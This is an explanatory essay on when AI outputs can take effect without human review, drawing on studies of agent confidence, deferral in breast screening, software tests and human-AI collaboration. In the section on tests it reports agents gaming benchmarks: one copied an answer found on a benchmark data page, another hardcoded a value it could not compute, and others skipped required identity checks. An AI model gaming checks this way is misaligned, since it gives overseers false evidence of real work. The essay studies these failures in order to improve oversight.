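If the scores for right and wrong outputs form bell curves of equal width, then d′ = √2 × z(AUROC), and we can work out how many errors the organization would withhold.

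| AUROC | d′ | Errors among the 200 withheld | Error rate among the 800 accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 20 | 10% |
| 0.54 | 0.1 | 24 | 9.5% |
| 0.65 | 0.5 | 36 | 8.0% |
| 0.75 | 1.0 | 50 | 6.3% |
| 0.87 | 1.6 | 70 | 3.75% |

By the same conversion, the human reviewer in the running example, with a d′ of 2.3, has an AUROC of about 0.95.

Withholding more outputs lowers the error rate further, but this soon becomes impractical if the AUROC is low. At an AUROC of 0.87, the organization could get the error rate down to 1% by accepting about 39% of outputs and checking or discarding the rest. At 0.75, it could accept only about 4%. These percentages depend on the bell-curve assumption, which is least reliable at such extremes.

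### How well agents judge their own work

Rabanser and colleagues measured calibration and discrimination in agents built on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used two benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline, and an agent succeeds if it leaves the booking database in the correct state. Each agent attempted every task five times. After it finished, the researchers asked it to rate its confidence in its answer from 0 to 100, with the record of its work available to it.

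Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, particularly Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where it got worse in some of the newest models. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that success is easier to predict on τ-bench than on GAIA, where agents browse the open web, because τ-bench agents have fewer possible actions and the simulated customer's replies may hint at whether things went well.

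The improvement on τ-bench started from a very low level. When the researchers plotted how accuracy changes as an agent withholds its least confident answers, most agents did no better on τ-bench than if they had withheld answers at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better than random. On GAIA, most agents did modestly better than random, but newer agents were not consistently better than older ones.

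The τ-bench results are also imprecise, because Rabanser and colleagues used only the 26 tasks with verified answers, with five attempts at each, for a total of 130 attempts. For an agent that fails a fifth of the time, the margin of error on an AUROC of 0.60 is about ±0.13, even if we treat repeated attempts at the same task as independent.

Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, lists an AUROC for each agent, from 0.54 to 0.75. In the running example, an AUROC of 0.54 would cut the error rate among the 800 accepted outputs from 10% to 9.5%, and an AUROC of 0.75 would cut it to 6.3%. The most accurate agent, which succeeded on 80% of tasks, has an AUROC of 0.54, tied for the lowest.

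Across the 15 agents on the dashboard, accuracy correlates at about 0.9 with the calibration score but only about 0.5 with the AUROC. Some of the improvement in calibration may therefore follow automatically from higher accuracy. An agent that always states 90% confidence goes from badly calibrated to well calibrated when its success rate rises from 30% to 85%, even though it is no better at spotting its failures. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that training has made recent models less overconfident, which could also be true.

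The final version of the study supports a more mixed conclusion than some summaries, which describe discrimination as stagnant. *The augmentation-automation boundary is discrimination not accuracy* takes that view and infers that making models more capable won't make their self-assessment good enough for automation, but it relies on an earlier version of the study, which covered 14 models released over 18 months. A heading on the dashboard also still uses the word "stagnates". The researchers closed three routes by which agents could reach GAIA's answers, so the earlier GAIA results may not be comparable with the final ones.

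The study does not include Claude Opus 4.8 or any model released after May 2026, so it can't show whether the newest models are better at identifying their own errors.

### Other signals of confidence

Rabanser and colleagues asked agents to state their confidence because most users of commercial models can't access the models' internal workings. A developer with access may get a better signal. In a comparison of four language models, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.60 for stated confidence and 0.63 to 0.75 for a calibrated measure based on the probabilities the model gave to its possible answers. Rescaling the stated confidence wouldn't close this gap, because the AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the outputs.

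*Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) compares eight signals on six sets of questions. One signal, the probability a model gives to its own answer being true, had AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.61, while the paper's new method reached 0.68 to 0.83. At 0.83, selective acceptance would withhold about 63 of the 100 errors in the running example. But on three of the six sets, the new method beat the best alternative by no more than 0.03. Results on short questions also may not apply to agents, which can make a mistake early in a long task and then report the result with confidence.

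Some experiments let a model decline to answer, which researchers call abstention. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), models abstained more often after wrong answers than after right ones in every combination of model and question set, so abstention carries some information about errors. In the same paper, however, stated confidence was a better guide to whether a model would stand by its answer than to whether the answer was right.

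Telling a model when to abstain may not help much. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) studies small models that answer questions using retrieved documents. It measures the error rate among accepted answers, averaged across all acceptance rates. The best abstention policy lowered this average only from 0.451 to 0.430.

Misleading documents make self-assessment difficult because a system bases both its answer and its confidence on the same evidence. If a document has the wrong date, a model may repeat that date and be confident because the document supports it. This resembles the earlier problem of a person and a machine whose errors overlap, except that a system rating its own answer usually has no other evidence.

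### Choosing which cases to hand over

Under deferral, the system passes selected cases to a person and handles the rest. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, argue that automation always involves choosing which cases to automate. Comparing an algorithm's average error rate with a person's hides this choice, because it assumes that one of them must handle every case.

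They describe the choice as an optimization problem. Let g(x) be the algorithm's expected error on case x, and f(x, k) the human error after k units of effort, such as k doctors reading the same scan. The aim is to minimize

sum of g(x) over automated cases + sum of f(x, k) over cases given to people

without spending more than the total human effort available. To solve it, an organization has to predict errors case by case for people as well as for the algorithm. A case on which the algorithm is likely to fail isn't worth deferring if the doctor is even more likely to fail.

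Raghu and colleagues tested the idea on retinal photographs used to diagnose an eye disease caused by diabetes. Several doctors had graded each photograph independently, and a group of doctors had then agreed on an answer that served as the correct one. One neural network decided whether the patient needed a specialist. Two more predicted how likely that network and the doctors were to be wrong about each photograph.

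Doctors alone had an error rate of about 5.5%, and the algorithm alone had one of about 4%. Dividing the cases between them in the best way lowered the error rate to about 3.5%. The doctors were less likely to err than the algorithm on only about 5% of photographs, but automating some cases also lets doctors spend more effort on the others. If the algorithm handles half the photographs, for example, two doctors can read each of the rest for the same total effort.

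The predictions also identified 44% of the photographs on which the algorithm made no errors. A simpler score based only on the algorithm's uncertainty identified 35%. An organization that considers a machine's error far worse than a doctor's might still automate such a group. But Raghu and colleagues chose the group's cutoff using the results on the same photographs, so the algorithm might make errors on a similar group of new ones. And even if an algorithm makes no errors on 500 cases, its true error rate could still be as high as about 0.6%.

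When the researchers divided the photographs by actual error rates instead of predicted ones, the combined results were significantly better. No real system would have those rates in advance, but the difference shows how much an organization could gain from better predictions. Raghu and colleagues suggest that work on these predictions might be more useful than further work on diagnosis.

The experiment used grades that doctors had already given, so no doctor knew that an algorithm had deferred a case. It therefore can't show how people would respond to seeing only deferred cases.

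### Deferral in breast screening

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial in Sweden tested a limited form of deferral. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

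*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's results for 105,915 women. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last screening.

| Outcome | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
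| Share of cancers that screening detected | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers had decided in advance to accept an interval cancer rate up to 20% higher in the AI group. The ratio between the groups was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The trial therefore met its target but didn't establish that AI reduces interval cancers. According to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, the AI also cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

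The rise in detection overstates how many short-term misses the AI prevented. The position paper reports 6.4 cancers found per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, a rise of 1.4, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have surfaced before the next screening. Finding them sooner may still help. The position paper notes that most were small invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes, which it cites as a sign of real benefit.

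A radiologist still judged every examination in MASAI, so the trial tested augmentation with less human effort. It provides good evidence that software can help decide where a second reader is needed, but it didn't test what happens when nobody reads the low-risk scans. It also can't separate the effect of reallocating readers from the effect of the marks on the images.

*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* illustrates what such a score can miss. In Norwegian screening data, the version of the software used in MASAI gave its top score to 87.1% of screen-detected cancers but only 45.0% of interval cancers. A newer version gave the top score to more of the cancers that radiologists were already finding (93.5%), but not to more of the ones they missed (44.5%).

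A deferral rule works best when it sends people the cases where their attention would change the result. In these data, however, MASAI's rule would have sent more than half of those interval cancers to only one reader. A second reader wouldn't have caught them all, since some interval cancers are not visible at screening.

Software can also add to human review without replacing any. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes an earlier study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI's results. If the AI's risk score was high enough, the case went to a consensus discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. This saves no reading time, but it keeps the radiologists' judgements independent of the AI's.

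### How deferral changes what people see

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* notes that radiologists in ordinary screening read hundreds of images a week, most of which show no sign of cancer. If software handled the clear cases on its own, radiologists would see fewer images, and a larger share would be suspicious or difficult.

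In the running example, errors make up 10% of all 1,000 outputs but 35% of the 200 that the system withholds (70 errors). A reviewer who reads only those 200, with the usual 75% detection rate and 5% false-alarm rate, catches about 53 errors. That is about one error for every four outputs read, compared with one for every 13 when the reviewer reads everything.

However, about 47 errors now take effect, 30 that the system accepted and about 17 that the reviewer missed, compared with 25 when the reviewer read everything. Deferral makes much better use of the reviewer's time here, but the reviewer never sees the system's confident errors, so even catching every error in the 200 deferred cases would leave 30.

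The reviewer's best criterion also changes. Errors are more common among the deferred outputs, so the reviewer should need less evidence to flag one, which is the reverse of the low-prevalence effect. If misses and false alarms are as harmful as before, then by the formula given earlier the reviewer should relax their criterion by about 0.7 standard deviations. This would raise their detection rate to about 91% and their false-alarm rate to 17%.

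That calculation assumes the reviewer's d′ is still 2.3. It may well be lower, because a system that defers low-confidence cases will often defer cases that are hard for people too. With a d′ of 1.0 and the same 17% false-alarm rate, the reviewer would catch only about half of the deferred errors.

The effect on skill is harder to predict. Reviewers get more practice with difficult cases and, if they are told the outcomes, more chances to learn from mistakes. But they see fewer ordinary cases, and a radiologist trained entirely on deferred scans might find normal scans suspicious. None of the studies above measured the effect on skill.

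Deferral also leaves a gap in the record of errors, because the reviewer's flags measure how often the deferred outputs are wrong but not how often the accepted ones are. If the system starts making a new kind of mistake with high confidence, the reviewer's figures may not change.

### Tests that don't depend on confidence

An external check can catch an error even when the system is confident in its output. A software test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. A proof checker confirms that every step of a formal proof, written in a precise logical language, follows from the rules. Both check the output itself, so a program that returns the wrong number fails the test whether the system that wrote it was 50% or 99% confident.

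*The augmentation-automation boundary is discrimination not accuracy* treats a good external check as a separate route to automation, available even to systems that cannot tell when they are wrong. Engineers can improve a check without waiting for a better model, for example by adding a test after every failure.

Agents also benefit from checks while they work. Kirgis (2025) reports that in an automated analysis of 2,184 agent runs, agents were nearly twice as likely to succeed when they could check a candidate solution. Some of this difference may arise because tasks with checkable answers are easier to begin with.

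A check, like a reviewer, has a detection rate and a false-alarm rate, and its value depends on how often the system is wrong. Suppose a test catches 90% of wrong programs and passes every right one. If 10% of programs are wrong, about 1.1% of those that pass will be wrong. If the tasks are so hard that 90% of programs are wrong, about 47% of those that pass will be wrong. Letting the system retry until a program passes produces more passing programs, but the same share of them is wrong.

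Retrying can make matters worse if the system learns from each failure how to pass the test without doing the task. The test is then no longer independent of the system's mistakes. Tests that the system writes itself have the same problem, because a system that has misunderstood a request may build the misunderstanding into both the program and the test.

Testing an agent is harder than testing a program, because an agent may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Rabanser and colleagues suggest requiring a minimum success rate, such as 95% of runs. To be 95% sure that an agent meets that standard, a tester needs at least 59 runs of the same task with no failures.

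A second language model can also check outputs, but its mistakes may overlap with the first model's, as Gemini's did with Sonnet's in the experiment by Shi and colleagues. Running a program gives evidence that neither model had, so a test can catch an error that both would miss.

### When a test misses what people wanted

An external check shows only that an output meets the condition somebody wrote down. Suppose a programmer wants software that sorts a list, and specifies only that each number in the result must be at least as large as the one before it. A program that always returns an empty list meets this condition, and a proof checker will accept a proof that it does. The proof is valid, but the programmer forgot to require that the result contain the same numbers as the original list.

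Customer service leaves more room for this kind of mistake. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an airline agent that changes a booking correctly but skips the identity check because the caller offered a booking reference. A test that checks only the final state of the database would pass the agent, yet someone who guessed another passenger's reference could exploit the same shortcut. The researchers therefore measured rule-breaking separately, but they had to use a language model to judge it, which can also be wrong.

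Agents sometimes get the expected answer in an unwanted way. Kirgis describes an agent running Claude Sonnet 3.7 that came across a page with a benchmark's data in a web search, opened it and found the answer. Another agent, running DeepSeek V3, failed to open a file it needed to reproduce a paper's results and answered with a value written directly into its code. Checking only the final answer doesn't show whether an agent solved the problem or copied the answer.

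Tests can also reject good work. An independent review found errors, including wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions, in 24 of the original 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. When an agent does a task correctly but the answer key is wrong, the test records a failure and the agent's justified confidence looks like overconfidence. The agents' calibration scores improved once the researchers removed the faulty tasks. CORE-Bench, another agent benchmark, also had grading errors, and correcting a few by hand raised the score of an agent running Claude Opus 4.5, according to Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*.

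Checks are easiest to write for narrow conditions. For example, software can block any attempt to delete files outside a particular folder, whatever the agent is trying to achieve. Rabanser and colleagues propose combining such strict limits with instructions in ordinary language, which can express more but are ambiguous. The limits would prevent some serious harm, but an agent could obey all of them and still do the task badly.

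The check also has to finish before the output takes effect. A software test can run before anyone installs the program. In breast screening, interval cancers reveal some of the scans that the readers and the software got wrong, but that can take two years. Researchers can use these cancers to judge whether a screening programme works, but the evidence comes too late to help the women whose cancers it missed.

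## How to draw the line between augmentation and automation

An organization that knows how well its reviewers and automated checks catch errors still has to decide which outputs can take effect without a person's judgement. It could automate once the system makes fewer mistakes than a person (accuracy), or once something other than a person can pick out the wrong outputs (discrimination). It could also automate once the system does better alone than with a person (joint performance), or once review costs more than it saves (cost). The organization would often reach different decisions about the same system depending on which criterion it used.

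### When the system is more accurate than the person

The accuracy criterion is correct if the person and the system can't share the job and every mistake does the same harm. That can happen when a decision must take effect faster than anyone can read it.

More often, the alternative to automation is a person who reviews the system's outputs. That person can be worse than the system at the task and still improve its results. Suppose the system is right on 900 of 1,000 outputs and the person, working alone, would be right on 800. The reviewer in the running example approves 880 of the system's outputs, 855 of which are right, and flags the other 120. If they replace each flagged output with their own answer, they need to get only 46 of the 120 right, or 38%, for the combined results to be better than the system's alone.

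In *Roles of AI in Collaboration with Humans*, Fügener, Walzner and Gupta used data from an experiment in which online workers sorted 100 images into ten classes. An image-recognition system classified 77 of the images correctly. In simulations based on the results, replacing one person per image with the system raised accuracy by 8.9 percentage points, while keeping the person and showing them the system's suggestion raised it by 11.7 points.

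An organization that automated because the system was more accurate than people would therefore have lost almost three points of accuracy. But in a subgroup where the system led by about 26 points, its suggestions raised people's accuracy by only 21.5 points, so automation was better. So the system's lead may need to be large to justify automation.

Accuracy also doesn't measure whether anyone can predict the failures. Rabanser and colleagues compare two models with the same accuracy, one of which always fails on the same identifiable tasks while the other fails on different tasks each time. An organization can avoid giving the first model the tasks it fails, but it can't do this with the second.

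### When something else can pick out the errors

Rabanser and colleagues recommend that reliability requirements rise with an agent's autonomy. They argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. A coding assistant's bad suggestion is only annoying if the programmer rejects it, whereas a customer-service agent's mistake reaches the customer. They think this explains why coding assistants spread widely despite their imperfect reliability.

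The discrimination criterion turns this into a rule to automate only when something other than the person can pick out the wrong outputs. That check could be a useful confidence score, a software test or a known list of tasks that the system fails. The rule explains why an organization might automate a system that writes well-tested programs but not an equally accurate one that writes letters to patients.

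Some programmers already seem to work this way. In *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, Macedo (2026) examined 50 published "loops", which are reusable specifications that let a coding agent work, check its result and try again without a person prompting each step. Half relied mainly on a deterministic check, such as whether a program produced the expected output, a fifth on a fixed rule, and 22% on another model's opinion. Only one loop relied mainly on a human checkpoint.

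Macedo classified the loops without running them, so the figures show which checks the loops' designers chose but not how many errors those checks catch. People who publish loops may also choose tasks that are easy to check.

Taken literally, the discrimination criterion is too strict when errors are harmless. It would require a person to approve every correction from a spelling program that is nearly always right. Rabanser and colleagues accept that separate measures of reliability are redundant for an agent that is always right, but they point out that current agents are far from always right on realistic tasks.

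The criterion must also specify how good the replacement check has to be, because almost any confidence score is slightly better than chance at distinguishing right outputs from wrong ones. The most natural comparison is with the person the check would replace. A software test that catches 60% of errors is worse than a reviewer who catches 75%, but much better than one who approves everything.

### When the pair does worse than the system alone

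Under the joint performance criterion, an organization keeps the person as long as the person and the system together perform better than the system alone. This happens when the person corrects more errors than they introduce by replacing correct outputs.

Fügener and colleagues derive a condition for this. Consider only advice that contradicts what the person would have answered alone. Automation beats augmentation when

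(odds that the system is right / odds that the person is right) > (share of wrong advice the person ignores / share of right advice the person ignores)

A system that is right 90% of the time has odds of 9, and a person who is right 80% of the time has odds of 4, so the left side is 9/4, or 2.25. If the person ignores 60% of the wrong advice and 20% of the right advice, the right side is 3 and the pair is right 91.2% of the time. If the person ignores only 40% of the wrong advice and still ignores 20% of the right advice, the right side falls to 2 and the pair is right 89.6% of the time, slightly less often than the system alone.

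Neither the person's accuracy nor the system's changed between these two cases. The outcome depended on per-instance discrimination, meaning whether the person ignored the right pieces of advice. The calculation assumes that the person is as likely to be right when the system is wrong as when it is right. If they tend to be wrong on the same cases, the pair does worse.

Showing people the system's confidence may not help them choose which suggestions to follow. Another 152 people in the image experiment saw how certain the system was of each suggestion. They gave less weight to its wrong advice, but also slightly less to its right advice, and they were hardly more accurate than people who saw only the suggestion. They seem to have become a little more reluctant to follow any advice.

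### Counting the same evidence twice

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* explains one way people misuse good advice. In its model, the benefit of AI assistance is the value of the new information the AI provides, minus the harm from combining that information badly.

The model treats evidence as a large collection of small clues. The person has seen some of them, and the AI has used some of them. The overlap is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. If an AI bases its estimate on ten clues and a doctor knows seven of them, the overlap is 70%. The doctor may mistakenly treat the AI's estimate as a fully independent opinion and so count those seven clues twice.

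An example from the paper shows how much it matters whether the AI's evidence is independent of the doctor's. Suppose one patient in 1,000 has a disease, and the doctor and the AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy patients. A flag from either one, considered alone, means a 6.5% chance of disease. If both flag the patient using different evidence, the chance is 83.1%. But if the AI only repeated what the doctor saw in the same X-ray, the chance is still 6.5%, and a doctor who took its flag as independent evidence would be far too confident.

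In the general model, the person and the AI estimate an unknown quantity, and the average squared error measures how well they do. Let τ₀ be the precision of what everyone knew beforehand, τ_H the precision of the person's evidence and τ_A that of the AI's, where higher precision means less uncertainty. With an overlap of λ, the errors are

- person alone: 1 / (τ₀ + τ_H)
- AI alone: 1 / (τ₀ + τ_A)
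- assisted person who double-counts: 1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A

The last term is the penalty for overlap, and it disappears when λ is zero. The table sets τ₀ and τ_H to 1.

| Precision of the AI's evidence | Person alone | AI alone | Assisted, 45% overlap | Assisted, 67% overlap | Assisted, 85% overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.472 | 0.507 | 0.536 |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.433 | 0.482 | 0.522 |
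| 1.15 | 0.500 | 0.465 | 0.422 | 0.473 | 0.514 |

In the model, any AI improves the person's estimates if the overlap is below 50%. At 45% overlap, the assisted person has the smallest error in every row, and automation would have a smaller error only if the AI's precision exceeded about 1.55.

At 67% overlap, a weak AI makes the person perform worse, which the paper calls impairment. When the AI's precision is between about 0.68 and 1.10, the assisted person outperforms both the person alone and the AI alone (complementarity). Above that range, the AI performs better by itself (automation).

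At 85% overlap, the assisted person is never the best choice. The organization should use either the person or the machine alone, whichever is better, so the accuracy criterion gives the right answer in this case.

In this model, automation outperforms a person assisted by AI only because people misuse the AI's information. With 67% overlap and an AI precision of 1.15, a person who combined the evidence perfectly would have an error of about 0.443, compared with 0.465 for the AI alone. Such a person always improves on the AI if they have any information it lacks. But the model treats the person's time as free, so even a tiny improvement justifies keeping them.

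The paper also concludes that automation is inevitable if AI keeps improving while people keep misusing it. In the model, this holds only if the clues available to the AI can make it precise enough. If the overlap is 25%, the AI needs about 2.6 times the person's precision before automation outperforms augmentation. If a doctor learns most of what matters by examining the patient, and the records available to the AI could never give it more than 0.8 times the doctor's precision, improving the AI will never get it to that threshold.

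According to the paper, developers should train AI to predict what people miss rather than what they already know. An interface could also show which parts of a recommendation are based on evidence the person has already seen.

### How people combine their judgement with an AI's

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested professional radiologists with and without AI predictions and with and without background information about the patient. Background information improved their diagnoses, but AI predictions did not consistently improve them and in some circumstances made them worse.

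The radiologists ignored the overlap between the AI's information and their own, as in the model above, but they also gave the AI's information too little weight, which the model leaves out. These mistakes can partly offset each other, because giving the AI's information less weight also reduces the double-counting of shared evidence.

Agarwal and colleagues concluded that unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, it is usually best to give each case to either a radiologist or the AI alone, rather than to a radiologist with AI assistance. This supports dividing up the cases, as in deferral, but not automating all of them.

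Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found a similar problem across many tasks in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. On average, people and AI together did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. It also tended to hurt in decision-making tasks, while results were better in tasks that involved creating something.

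This is strong evidence against assuming that a person always improves a better system's decisions. But the comparison is demanding, since the combinations usually beat people working alone. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so they predate current AI. An average across many tasks also can't show whether a particular reviewer helps in a particular workplace.

More recently, Shi and colleagues found that three-person committees were often right on items that the AI got wrong. They also tested committees with two kinds of AI assistance. In one, Sonnet offered up to three possible answers with reasons. In the other, Gemini split the task into parts and filled in its high-confidence answers.

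| Committee accuracy | Without assistance | With assistance |
|---|---|---|
| All items, Sonnet's help | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| All items, Gemini's help | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Items Sonnet got wrong, Sonnet's help | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Items Gemini got wrong, Gemini's help | 36.2% | 21.8% |

The committees corrected far fewer of the models' errors but did better on items the models got right, so overall accuracy hardly changed. On detailed plans for unsafe actions, which an overseer would most want to catch, the committees' accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with Sonnet's help and to 84.9% with Gemini's.

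People also had trouble recognizing a right answer among Sonnet's suggestions. When Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another suggestion was right, those who picked a suggestion chose the right one only 11% of the time in one set of tasks and 16% in another.

Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons don't show that the assistance caused the changes. On some items, the assistants also had no web search, although the models had it when the researchers measured their accuracy. Still, the results fit the concern that advice makes human errors more like the AI's.

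Choosing between the human and AI answers afterwards didn't solve the problem. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence signal and type of assistance. Even when they picked the best selection rule for each combination in hindsight, the result was on average 0.3 points worse than always using the human's answers or always using the AI's, whichever was better.

The figures for Gemini show a weakness in the joint performance criterion. Committees assisted by Gemini scored two points higher than unaided committees and about one point higher than Gemini alone. The criterion therefore favours the assisted arrangement, although differences that small could be due to chance. But unaided committees corrected many more of Gemini's errors. If those errors are much more harmful than wrongly rejecting a good answer, unaided committees may be the better safeguard.

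### When review costs more than it saves

The cost criterion takes such differences in harm into account. Suppose the reviewer in the running example, who catches 75% of wrong outputs and flags 5% of right ones, looks at every output. Let a false alarm cost 1 and each review 0.1. Review pays for itself if an error costs more than

(cost of a review + false-alarm rate × share of outputs that are right × cost of a false alarm) / (detection rate × error rate)

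With a 10% error rate, this is (0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9) / (0.75 × 0.1), or about 1.9. The last column of the table shows the result after the reviewer's d′ falls from 2.3 to 1.0 and they catch only 26% of errors.

| System's error rate | Break-even cost of an error, 75% detection | Break-even cost of an error, 26% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.9 | 5.6 |
| 1% | 20 | 58 |
| 0.1% | 200 | 580 |

At a 0.1% error rate, the better reviewer is therefore still worth having if an error does more harm than about 200 false alarms. That might be true of a missed cancer but not of a misfiled invoice. A reviewer who approves everything isn't worth having however harmful an error is, because the review takes time without preventing any errors.

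To use these figures, an organization only has to judge whether the cost of an error is above or below the break-even point, which may be easy when the two are far apart.

The calculation can also be done separately for parts of a caseload. In the deferral example, 70 of the 100 errors were among the 200 outputs with the lowest confidence. Reviewing those 200 breaks even if an error costs 0.5, while reviewing the other 800 breaks even only if an error costs about 5.3. If an error costs 3, reviewing all 1,000 outputs saves 80 after costs, so a calculation for the whole batch would justify it, but reviewing only the 200 saves 131.

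Fügener and colleagues found something similar when they used a simulation to divide 100 images, with 100 people available. The simulation automated the 64 easiest images, assigned 16 to one person each with the system's advice, and assigned the remaining 20 to several people each. Accuracy was 19.5 points higher than when one person worked alone on each image, compared with 11.7 points higher when everyone got advice on every image.

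The average cost of an error can mislead if a few errors cause most of the harm. Suppose 100 of 10,000 outputs are wrong, and 99 of those errors cost 1 each and one costs 5,000. Their average cost is about 51, well above the break-even point of 20. But if the reviewer has only a 20% chance of catching the expensive error, review prevents about 1,070 in expected harm and costs about 1,500. The value of review therefore depends on how often the reviewer catches the harmful errors, which a single detection rate may not show.

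If another check is available, the person should be compared with that check. Suppose a software test catches 60 of the 100 errors in the running example, raises no false alarms and costs almost nothing to run. The person catches 15 more errors, but costs 145 in reviews and false alarms. The person is the better choice only if each of those 15 errors would cost more than about 9.7 if missed.

This simple calculation leaves out some benefits of review, such as the record of errors and the practice it gives. Gan and Gan's model includes the value of practice when a checker fails. The simple calculation also leaves out what the reviewer could do with the time instead, and including that would favour automation. An organization that counts only its own losses will underestimate the harm from an error when customers or patients bear most of it.

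### Where the criteria disagree

In each situation below, the system is more accurate than the person working alone, and the person finds the right answer for 60% of the outputs they flag. Reviews and false alarms cost the same as before.

| Situation | Accuracy | Discrimination | Joint performance | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of outputs wrong, reviewer catches 75%, an error costs 10 | Automate | Keep review | Keep review | Keep review |
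| 0.1% wrong, same reviewer, an error costs 5 | Automate | Keep review | Automate | Automate |
| 10% wrong, reviewer approves everything, an error costs 1,000 | Automate | Keep review | No difference | Review is wasted |
| Like the first row, but a free test catches 95% of errors and rejects nothing right | Automate | Automate | Keep review | Automate |

The accuracy criterion favours automation every time because it doesn't account for the reviewer or the harm. The discrimination criterion keeps review in the second row even though the errors are rare and minor. The joint performance criterion keeps review in the last row because it compares the human and system together only with the system alone and leaves out the test.

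The cost criterion is the most general because it uses the information behind the other three. It includes accuracy as the error rate, and discrimination as the checker's detection and false-alarm rates, whether the checker is a person or a machine. It reduces to joint performance when review adds no cost and every mistake in the final result does the same harm.

In the third row, however, comparing costs can't settle the choice between review and automation, because each output carries an expected loss of 100 either way. The organization should probably find a reviewer who can catch the errors or stop using the system. The discrimination criterion helps here because it leads people to ask what will catch the errors. It gives the wrong answer only if they assume that the current reviewer catches them.

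### When a person signs but the output decides

Work can also shift from augmentation to automation without anyone deciding to automate it. Suppose an insurance assessor reads each claim and then looks at the system's recommendation. To save time, the assessor starts looking at the recommendation first and reads the file only when the recommendation seems odd. Eventually the claims system gets a button that approves a whole page at once. By then the recommendation determines every decision, although the assessor still signs each one.

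A simple test for telling augmentation from automation is to compare claims for which the system made the same recommendation and check whether the assessor decided differently when the facts were different. If the recommendation alone is enough to predict every decision, the arrangement is automation in practice, regardless of how the law treats the assessor's signature.

The child welfare screeners in Allegheny County passed this test. Among families with similar displayed risk scores, they were more likely to investigate those whose scores were too low, so their decisions depended on something not in the displayed score.

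Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, offer a way to measure this influence. They distinguish the role that an organization assigns to a person from the person's causal responsibility, which is what their involvement actually contributes to the outcome. The measure comes from information theory. Applied to a reviewer's decision, it is

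responsibility = H(decision, given the system's output) / H(decision)

where H is entropy, a measure of how hard something is to predict. The result is 0 if the output completely determines the decision, and 1 if knowing the output doesn't help predict it at all.

Suppose a system recommends refusing half of all benefit claims. An official who always follows its recommendations has 0% responsibility. One who overrides 1% of them, split evenly between approvals and refusals, has about 8%, and one who overrides 10% has about 47%.

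The measure doesn't show whether the official's influence improves the decisions. Someone who overrides a random 10% of recommendations gets the same 47% as someone who overrides exactly the 10% that are wrong. Random overrides make the decisions vary, but not with the facts of the case. To tell the two apart, an organization also has to know whether the overrides fall on wrong outputs, which d′ measures.

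A careful reviewer can also have a low responsibility value. If the system is right 99.9% of the time, a reviewer who catches every error and raises no false alarms has a responsibility of only about 1%. The value can even be zero for someone behaving sensibly. *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, 2019) applied the model to a common fault in a dairy factory. The automation was so much more capable than the operator that the best policy was to follow it every time, so the operator contributed nothing unique to the outcome.

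Putting such an operator in the control room doesn't create a human check on that fault. It may still be worth having someone there for other faults, but the organization shouldn't count on their judgement for this one.

### Approving less and interrupting more

The test is harder to apply to AI agents because they take many actions, and a person can intervene at any point. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines this in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. By default, users must approve each action, but they can let the agent act without asking.

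New users let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among people with about 750 sessions of experience, this rises to more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, from when it starts until it stops.)

Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving every action to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes the rise in interruptions as slight. Both descriptions are fair, since the rate almost doubles but more than 90% of turns still go uninterrupted. Some of the change may also come from differences between people who keep using the product and those who give up early, or from users turning off a default they never wanted.

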